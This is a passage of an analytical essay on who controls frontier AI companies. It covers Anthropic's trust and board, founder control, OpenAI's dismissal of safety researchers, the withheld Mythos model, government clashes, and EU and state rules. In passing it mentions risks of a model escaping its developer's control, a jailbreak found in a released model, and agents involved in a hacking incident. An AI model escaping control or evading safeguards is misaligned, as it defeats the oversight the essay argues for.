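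The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself. It would have to act through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors it elects could vote to remove him, and if they refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. The trust also has no stated veto over a release, so it would have to go through the board to stop one. That might take weeks, whereas a chief executive can release a model in an afternoon. Two of the directors form a committee on safety and risk, which could move faster if the full board supported it.

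A vacancy can weaken the trust further. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in early October. The trust had the power to fill four of them, but one of the four was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the board tied, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trust's directors would therefore not be a majority until the trustees filled the empty seat.

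Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public later that month. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have almost no say over who runs the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that this could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors.

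The company has a serious argument for this. Investors may want a model released sooner than is safe, and a chief executive who has to please them may give in. Being open to removal is good only if the people who can remove the leader care about the right things. Amodei also cannot use the founders' share alone, because a majority of the seven decides how to use it. But the founders are close colleagues who left OpenAI together, and two of them are siblings, so they may well find it harder to resist one another than to resist investors.

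It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, and says the required majority would grow over time. According to loops, the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be by then or what information the trustees could demand.

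Neither company clearly has the better arrangement. OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly, but nearly all the other members of the nonprofit's board also run the company. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business but must act through other people. If they tried to replace Amodei, they could face what OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The founders and much of the staff might threaten to leave with him, and a trust has no more power than a board to make them stay.

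### Founders nobody can outvote

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and his shares, which carry ten votes each, give him a majority of the votes. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. This arrangement is common at technology companies, and its defenders say it lets a founder take a long view. But people who see a problem can do little more than complain. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, and the company had resisted them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Their concerns were about social media, but activists worried about a dangerous AI model would face the same majority.

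Similarly, nobody at xAI or its owner, SpaceX, could easily remove Musk. He runs both companies, and SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in 2026 concentrated power in his hands. Yet during the lawsuit he argued that Altman should lose his job for betraying OpenAI's mission.

Zuckerberg and Musk may make good decisions about AI, but the objection to founder control is that if one of them makes a bad decision, everyone else has to wait for him to recognize the mistake. On this view, a founder with a majority of the votes has a duty to give up some of that power, for example by letting an independent committee block a release and promising not to replace its members for doing so. That promise would be weaker than OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general because nobody could enforce it.

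### Staff and outside evaluators

At all four companies, the people who can overrule the chief executive rely on employees to tell them when something is wrong, because employees run the tests and read the logs and so usually see a danger first. Outside evaluators can check whether the company has described the danger honestly. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records. In September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators wider access.

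On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the week before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up. In July over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for such a slowdown.

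OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR each of the three had violated its policies more than once.

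The researchers think these were pretexts. Korbak said managers told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said they accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both had exchanged messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of leaking details of its model designs to a news site, which he denies. Korbak and Balesni said the disappearing messages in these chats were one reason for the dismissals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* quotes Korbak's reply that such messages are a basic security practice. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

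Wang, by contrast, said managers had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the company had not done so. They write that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

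Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same secrets or violating the researchers' privacy. A developer has good reason to guard its model designs, which a rival or a hostile government could use. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches, judged them and chose how much to explain. If it had wanted to get rid of people who worked too closely with METR, the public would have seen much the same thing.

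The firings may have a bad effect on other employees even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, because nobody had told them exactly what the three did wrong. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it will not help much for OpenAI to say it welcomes criticism, since it would say that in any case, and that it would have to give something up to show employees that safety advocacy does not harm their careers.

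Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators, which the researchers requested in their letter, would be a start. OpenAI could also let the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect, with access to all the evidence. The committee could then tell the remaining staff whether the reasons were genuine without revealing any secrets. This would be much more convincing if the committee had its own lawyers and more members from outside the company's board.

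Outside evaluators are harder to dismiss quietly, but the company still decides what they see. Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, although they may not receive information about the designs of its models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Some secrecy is reasonable, but evaluators who cannot publish a finding should at least be able to give it to the directors who can stop a release.

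Employees do not always push for caution. In 2023 they forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back by threatening to resign. That threat was much more effective than the letter on pacing that 394 of them signed in 2026, partly because mass resignations could have destroyed the company within a week. A board that relies on staff as a check should therefore worry about what staff have to gain. Employees who own valuable stock may be honest about a danger and still oppose any delay that would lower the share price.

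### When everyone can say no

The main objection is that dividing control also divides responsibility. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital. The chief executive says the safety committee approved the release. The committee's members say they relied on the company's tests, the testers say they warned a manager, and the evaluators say they saw only part of the results. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and adding checks makes it worse because more people are involved. Someone who controls everything, like Zuckerberg, can't shift responsibility to a committee.

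But giving someone the power to stop a decision does not have to make the person who made it less responsible. If a doctor prescribes a fatal dose and the pharmacist misses it, the doctor is as much to blame as if nobody had been there to check. The pharmacist is also to blame, for failing at a different task. Similarly, a chief executive remains responsible for proposing a release, and the committee is responsible for how carefully it reviewed the proposal.

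Sole control has the benefit of making it clear whom to blame, but that person is not accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody inside the company can demand an explanation or impose a consequence. At Meta, for example, it is clear who is in charge, but shareholders who wanted answers about children's safety could not get them by voting.

The objection is stronger when nobody has written down who does what. OpenAI's committee has authority over "safety and security", but the company has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so the public does not know, for instance, whether the committee must approve a risky test inside the company or only a release to customers. If such a test went wrong, the executives might say it was the committee's job to stop it, and the committee might say nobody had asked it to review the test. OpenAI could prevent much of this by publishing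 the relevant terms.

People who oversee a leader should also have to explain their decisions. OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman without giving reasons that others could assess, which is partly why it lost the argument. A committee that approves a model should record who voted for it, what evidence they saw and which objections they rejected. Otherwise a chief executive can use the approval as an excuse, and nobody can tell whether the committee looked for problems before approving the model.

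## The view that private leaders lack the authority to decide alone

Some critics argue that the leaders of a frontier developer have no right to make certain decisions for everyone else, even if they make them well. Political philosophers call this right legitimate authority. The critics think better oversight inside the company cannot give them this right. Even with an independent board, honest reports from its staff and a chief executive whom the directors could easily replace, the developer would still be a private company, and most of the people its models could harm would have no vote in it.

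Amodei has come close to accepting this view. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few people at a few companies were making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for wanting regulation. A few months later, he said that power over AI had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Feeling uneasy about power does not give a leader the right to it, and one who admits this much has to explain why he still makes the decisions.

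### Risks that nobody agreed to

A chief executive who signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, or accepts a duty to answer for whatever a model does, gains no permission to endanger anyone. A surgeon may do something dangerous to a patient who agrees to it, but she may not operate on a stranger without asking, even if she promises in advance to apologise and pay for any injury. Her promise would only settle what she owed afterwards. Such a promise is also worthless if the harm leaves nobody to receive an apology.

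Some people at AI companies think AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend), puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Such estimates are personal guesses about AI as a whole, and other experts put the danger far lower. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

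The argument is more reasonable if it requires anyone who imposes a grave risk to get permission from a public process that the people at risk can influence. If it required every affected person to agree, nobody could drive a car. Pedestrians never consent to a particular driver, but they can vote for the legislators who set the speed limit and decide who gets a licence. American law gives drug companies and nuclear plants this kind of permission, under detailed conditions. Congress has set no comparable conditions for frontier AI.

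A developer could reply that in a free country people may do whatever the law does not forbid. That is a good reply for most new products, but a weaker one for a danger that legislators have barely had time to understand, because the absence of a law probably means that they have not decided yet. The reply is weaker still if the company has lobbied against laws that would have addressed the danger.

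### Asking for authority

William Saunders spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI before resigning. In 2024 he published *Principles for the AGI Race*, which asks how people who build a dangerous technology should make decisions when they may be biased or mistaken. His first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, this would ideally mean involving people in other countries and trying to find out what the public thinks.

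Saunders draws on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without telling most of Congress. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but says it should be justified by a specific threat based on real intelligence, not by a general fear of helping an enemy. A company can ask for guidance on hypothetical cases before they arise, which reveals nothing about what it has built. At the very least, people with no money or power at stake should take part in the decision. Saunders doubts that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers.

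His second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh them, perhaps tenfold. Among the evidence a developer might offer, he ranks testing combined with a safety case that scientists broadly accept as strong. He ranks a patch that stops one dangerous behaviour as weak if nobody understands what caused the behaviour, because nobody can know how many similar problems remain.

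Saunders began thinking about these principles while OpenAI was writing its first safety framework. An early draft did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "Critical" danger, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether the safeguards were good enough and could overrule the internal advisers. Even with this promise, the company alone was deciding a question that concerned everyone's safety.

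Critics of the first principle worry that a very broad audience will apply crude standards. They fear that someone will misunderstand whatever a company publishes, and that the company will respond by publishing less until only its press office speaks. They would rather have a few trusted people examine the company closely, in public view. This is a good way to judge evidence, but a small group of experts has no special right to decide how much danger everyone should accept in return for faster medical research, because that is not a technical question.

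Other critics think informing the public matters more than asking its permission. In their view, if people knew what the models could do and how companies judged them safe, they could respond through ordinary politics. That would work only if someone outside the company had the power to act on the information in time. The tenfold margin is the most doubtful part of Saunders's proposal, because hardly anyone could prove that a frontier model's benefits were ten times its risks. The requirement would therefore stop honest developers but not those willing to falsify their estimates.

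### Who gets Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release. It was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had withheld a system as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019. The article also reports that some security experts doubted the most alarming claims.

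Anthropic chose the members of a group it called Project Glasswing and gave them access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, along with more than 40 others.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary because other models would soon have similar abilities and the software industry needed time to prepare. An open release would have given criminals a powerful tool before the flaws were fixed, and a long public debate would have used up the time defenders needed. American law also did not designate anyone else who could have made the decision.

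Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, objects in Persuasion (2026) that no outside agency took part in the decision to build a model like Mythos, and that Anthropic then decided alone what to do about it. Scorah and Petras, in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026), argue that workers and watchdogs should have been included alongside the big companies. A few weeks after the announcement, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. Just Security concludes that people should be relieved at Anthropic's restraint, but alarmed that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill.

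Anthropic made three separate decisions, and the objection does not apply equally to all of them. The decision to withhold Mythos from the public is the easiest to defend, because nobody needs a mandate to refrain from selling something dangerous. The decision to build it is harder, because that created a danger for people who had no say. Guirado notes that Anthropic did not aim for the model's hacking abilities, which emerged as it improved the model's coding and reasoning. But a developer that cannot predict what a more capable model will be able to do has more reason to consult others before training it.

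A private company's lack of authority is most obvious when it chooses its partners. Fixing a flaw in Windows protects nearly everyone, so it made sense to start with the largest software makers. After that the choices become political, such as whether a bank in New York should come before a public hospital in Nairobi, or an American ally before a neutral country. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes Anthropic's explanation: "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." That may well have been correct, but it does not explain why Anthropic should choose who gets access.

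When Anthropic announced the model, it said it had been discussing it with US officials. By Saunders's standard, it should have gone further and asked a public body to choose the members of Glasswing, or at least to approve the criteria. If officials had refused or taken too long, Anthropic would have had a much better claim to decide for itself.

### "Someone less careful would build it"

Leaders who admit that nobody chose them usually defend themselves by arguing that their rivals will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it. Amodei (2026) develops this defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks Anthropic can reduce the danger from the whole industry by setting an example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic recruits someone because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down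 why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

This defence can fail even if the company is more careful than all its rivals. Suppose that without the company, its rivals would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company's good example cuts this by 3 percentage points, but competition with it makes the rivals hurry, which adds 2 points, and its own models add another 2. The total risk is then 11%, slightly higher than it would be without the company. If its example had cut the risk by 5 points instead, the total would be 9% and the defence would succeed. Nobody can measure these numbers well, and the person estimating them may have billions of dollars at stake. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

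The defence can justify taking the job if the rivals are real and close, if the leader's company is safer in ways that outsiders can check, and if the leader has seriously tried the alternatives to racing. Saunders warns against racing when there is no real rival. Some physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would build the bomb first. Once it became clear that he was nowhere near doing so, Joseph Rotblat resigned, but most of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

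By the same reasoning, a leader who races only because rivals are careless should slow down when the company has a comfortable lead or when the rivals are willing to slow down too, and should stop if the company turns out to be no safer than they are. Saunders thinks a company should write down such conditions in advance, and that during a stop its staff could make existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. A leader should also be willing to hand the work to someone safer. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI and to help it instead, though Saunders thought the promise mostly unrealistic.

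Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is too weak, because a company with no safety plan and no clear path to one can keep building for years without ever concluding that safety is impossible. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to find one. A better condition would require the company to stop at a stated level of capability unless it had a plan that outside experts accepted.

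The biggest problem with the defence is that every leader can use it. Guirado thinks all the leading companies have the same motive, "If I don't build it, someone else will." Thompson rejected the ordinary version of this excuse because it would clear everyone of blame. Amodei's version is better because it adds that his company does the work more safely. Not every leader can be right about this, since some company has to be the least careful. But that company's leader may be as sincere as the others and has the same reasons to believe their company is safer. If all the leaders act on this belief, together they will create the race they use as an excuse.

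The argument that careful companies must hurry to stay ahead of careless ones cannot replace public authority, because it depends on a comparison that the companies' own leaders are badly placed to make. An outside body could compare their safety practices and require the careless companies to improve, which would also remove the careful ones' reason to hurry.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the dangers but were locked in a race because "they believe no one else will act responsibly." He called entering that race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

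Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected the pressure to win would eventually make it cut corners. He also gave up shares that would have vested two months later, so he had no obvious financial motive. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but stayed in his own job.

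Leaving and staying both seem reasonable for a researcher. One person's departure does little to slow a large company, and someone who stays may improve its safety work. A chief executive has less excuse for merely carrying on, because he or she can change what the company does and ask its rivals to do the same.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for the kind of slowdown that AI companies' employees had requested in July, not a halt. He wrote that AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately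 committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed that the pace should slow, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

These statements weaken the leaders' own defence, because an American developer cannot easily claim that no rival would slow down when the heads of its main rivals have publicly said they want to. Agreements between competitors to hold back a product can still break competition law, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. But a leader who names these obstacles has a duty to help remove them, for example by asking Congress to let the companies agree on limits.

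Slowing AI development would not by itself answer the legitimacy argument, because the same people might still set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not design its own oversight. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they examine. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

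Anthropic's conduct since then gives both sides some evidence. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to prevent. But in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. A fair test of his sincerity will be whether Anthropic supports a strong bill, including the parts that would cost it money, once such a bill has a real chance of passing.

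### Giving the decision to the public

Several proposals in Congress would give public bodies more say over frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Sanders and Casar's ban would go much further. As Kyler explains in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (2026), it would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up safeguards, and permanently forbid superintelligence. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

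| Proposal | Who would decide on a release | Who would test the model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The company, unless the government blocks a dangerous model | Independent organisations | House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat. No Republican has formally joined the new version |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve advanced models first | Independent organisations | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
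| SAFE AI Act | The company, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, which would forbid superintelligence outright | The new department would set the safeguards | Bill from Sanders and Casar |

The most important difference is that if officials do nothing, a company can release its model under FRONTIER but has to wait under MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The legitimacy argument supports MONITOR's rule for the most dangerous models, because a company then needs permission before it imposes the risk. However, a slow or understaffed agency could delay useful models for months.

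The timing of the checks matters too. Anthropic had already built Mythos before anyone outside the company could object. An approval requirement that applies only to releases would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. SAFE AI would have officials test a model before the developer uses it internally, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to giving the public a say in what companies build, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in this industry.

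Amodei offers a reason for this kind of worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he describes political institutions as very slow. Their slowness is a good reason to give a regulator emergency powers now and work out the detailed rules later, but a poor reason to leave the decisions with companies, since slowing AI development would also give legislators time to catch up.

Congress may not pass any of these proposals. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans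 in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has preferred voluntary measures, such as the accord he and several AI leaders signed in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

Most of the people at risk would have no say in even a perfect American law, because foreigners cannot vote for Congress. The law would still be a large improvement on a company's private decision, because American voters could remove the people responsible and foreign governments would have an official body to negotiate with.

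### When the government is the danger

Many people who distrust AI companies also distrust the government, and a dispute in early 2026 gave them reason to. The US Defense Department wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. When talks failed in late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a hostile power might exploit.

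Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel version of the label while it considered the case.

The Defense Department used a form of the legitimacy argument, reasoning that soldiers answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, so an unelected chief executive should not decide what they may do. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, officials can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans, and AI can now assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company also thought its models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves.

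Anthropic had the better case. The legitimacy argument limits what a company may do to people without their permission, but it does not require the company to help the government with whatever it wants. The Defense Department could buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours. A refusal would be harder to defend if one company had the only suitable model, because its terms of sale would effectively be national policy. The Next Web reports that the government had come to depend on Mythos, so that situation is no longer a remote possibility.

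Another confrontation followed in June, when Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's public model Fable 5. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that the White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models completely. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that it had 90 minutes to do so.

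The order may have been sensible, since 90 minutes is not too fast if a jailbreak really exposes dangerous abilities. But the same administration had tried to punish Anthropic a few months earlier, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was protecting the public or putting pressure on a company it disliked. A government that can switch off any model on short notice could use that power to favour a friendly developer or to obtain surveillance tools that another developer had refused to provide.

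Saunders's seventh principle is not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable, and he applies it to governments as well as companies. The scientists who helped start the atomic bomb project had no say in how it ended. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, organised a petition in 1945 asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using it. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

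It matters which part of the government gets the power and on what terms. A law that Congress has debated, with published standards and a right of appeal, gives officials far better authority than a White House order with no public explanation. Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a draft senators were negotiating in September would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Emergency orders need a similar check. Congress could let officials take a model down within minutes, but have the order expire after a week or two unless they persuaded a judge to extend it.

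## What laws and company policies now require of named people

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but the people who run AI companies already have to deal with European rules, state laws, a White House accord and their own companies' policies. Nearly all of these put duties on the company. Some also require the company to assign each part of the work to specific people, so that none of them can easily claim later that a danger was someone else's job.

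### Four jobs in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

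Commitment 8 of the safety chapter deals with who does what. It divides the work into four responsibilities:

- Ownership means managing the risks from day to day and leading the response to a serious incident. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, who give parts of it to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and keeping a check on them, including by assessing the risks. At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, has this job.
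- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is good enough. A head of internal audit would normally do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.
- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.

The code presumes that a company with this arrangement has met the requirement. A company can use another arrangement if that suits it better, and a small company can assign oversight to a single director.

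The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Someone who did both would be judging their own work, and their pay and reputation would probably depend on launching models on time. The code also keeps the people who create the risks responsible for them. If the chief risk officer were responsible instead, the head of product could treat safety as another department's problem and push for whatever that department failed to stop.

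The company's directors and executives must ensure that each of these people has enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. Computing power matters because thorough tests of a frontier model need the same scarce chips that researchers want for training the next one. If a safety team has to ask the head of research for chips, it may be unable to run those tests even though no one has overruled it.

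Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The term is vague, but the code gives some signs of such a culture: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and incentives do not reward excessive risks. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on the reports it receives. The company also does not punish anyone for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe. The surveys may be the most useful sign, because a board can compare their results from year to year.

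### One release under the code

Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent that is also good at finding flaws in other people's software. The company's framework must already define levels of danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards required at each level. The head of product is responsible for the risk, so she has her teams run the tests. The results put the agent one level higher than any of the company's earlier models.

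The chief risk officer, who does not work for the head of product, assesses the risk. He finds that the filters against malicious use nearly always work, but he thinks the margin for error is too small, because hackers will try much harder than the testers did. Under the code, the company may not go ahead while it judges the risk unacceptable. It must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. The head of product therefore limits the agent to customers whom the company has vetted, and her engineers strengthen the filters. After new tests, the chief risk officer accepts the risk.

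The head of internal audit checks whether staff ran every test the framework requires and whether the second assessment was as strict as the first. She does not repeat the tests. She reports to the board's risk committee, which can ask why the people who built the first set of filters thought they were good enough.

By the time the agent goes on sale, the company must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, what would change that judgement and how the company decided to proceed. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version first.

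If the agent later damages a hospital, investigators will know whom to question about the tests, the assessment, the audit and the board's review. A warning is also less likely to stop two levels below the chief executive, because the chief risk officer has a duty to look for it and does not depend on the product managers' goodwill.

However, the code does not specify the most important person, the one who makes the final decision to release a model. Nor does it specify what happens if the chief risk officer calls the risk unacceptable and the chief executive disagrees. Each company can settle these questions itself, though its report must describe how it made the release decision. An official who read that the chief executive had overruled the risk officer would know whom to ask about it. The public might never find out, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only when this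 helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### California and New York

At least three American states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

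The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks.

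| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | The developer | The developer |
| People it must name | None | Certain owners and contacts, in a statement to the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on risks from models used inside the company | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
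| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, but American statutes normally use that word for companies too. If a chief executive approved a false statement about a model's dangers, SB 53 would penalize the company, not the executive. Other laws, such as those against fraud, might make the executive personally liable.

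New York came a little closer to requiring developers to name a responsible person. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis from before the amendments passed, lists a duty to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. DWT's summary of the amended law includes no such duty. Instead, large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and identify some of their owners and a point of contact. Officials will know whom to call, but that person may have had no say over the model.

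The department already requires the chief executive of each bank and insurer it supervises to sign a yearly statement on whether the company followed its cybersecurity rules. It could perhaps make a rule requiring a similar statement from frontier developers, but the rule would need a sound basis in the RAISE Act. The statement would be close to the certificate that California legislators removed from SB 1047.

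Legislators in California and New York reduced the penalties before the laws were final. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The smallest companies subject to the heaviest duties have $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. Fines this small will not deter a founder, so the laws will probably work mainly through the disclosures they require.

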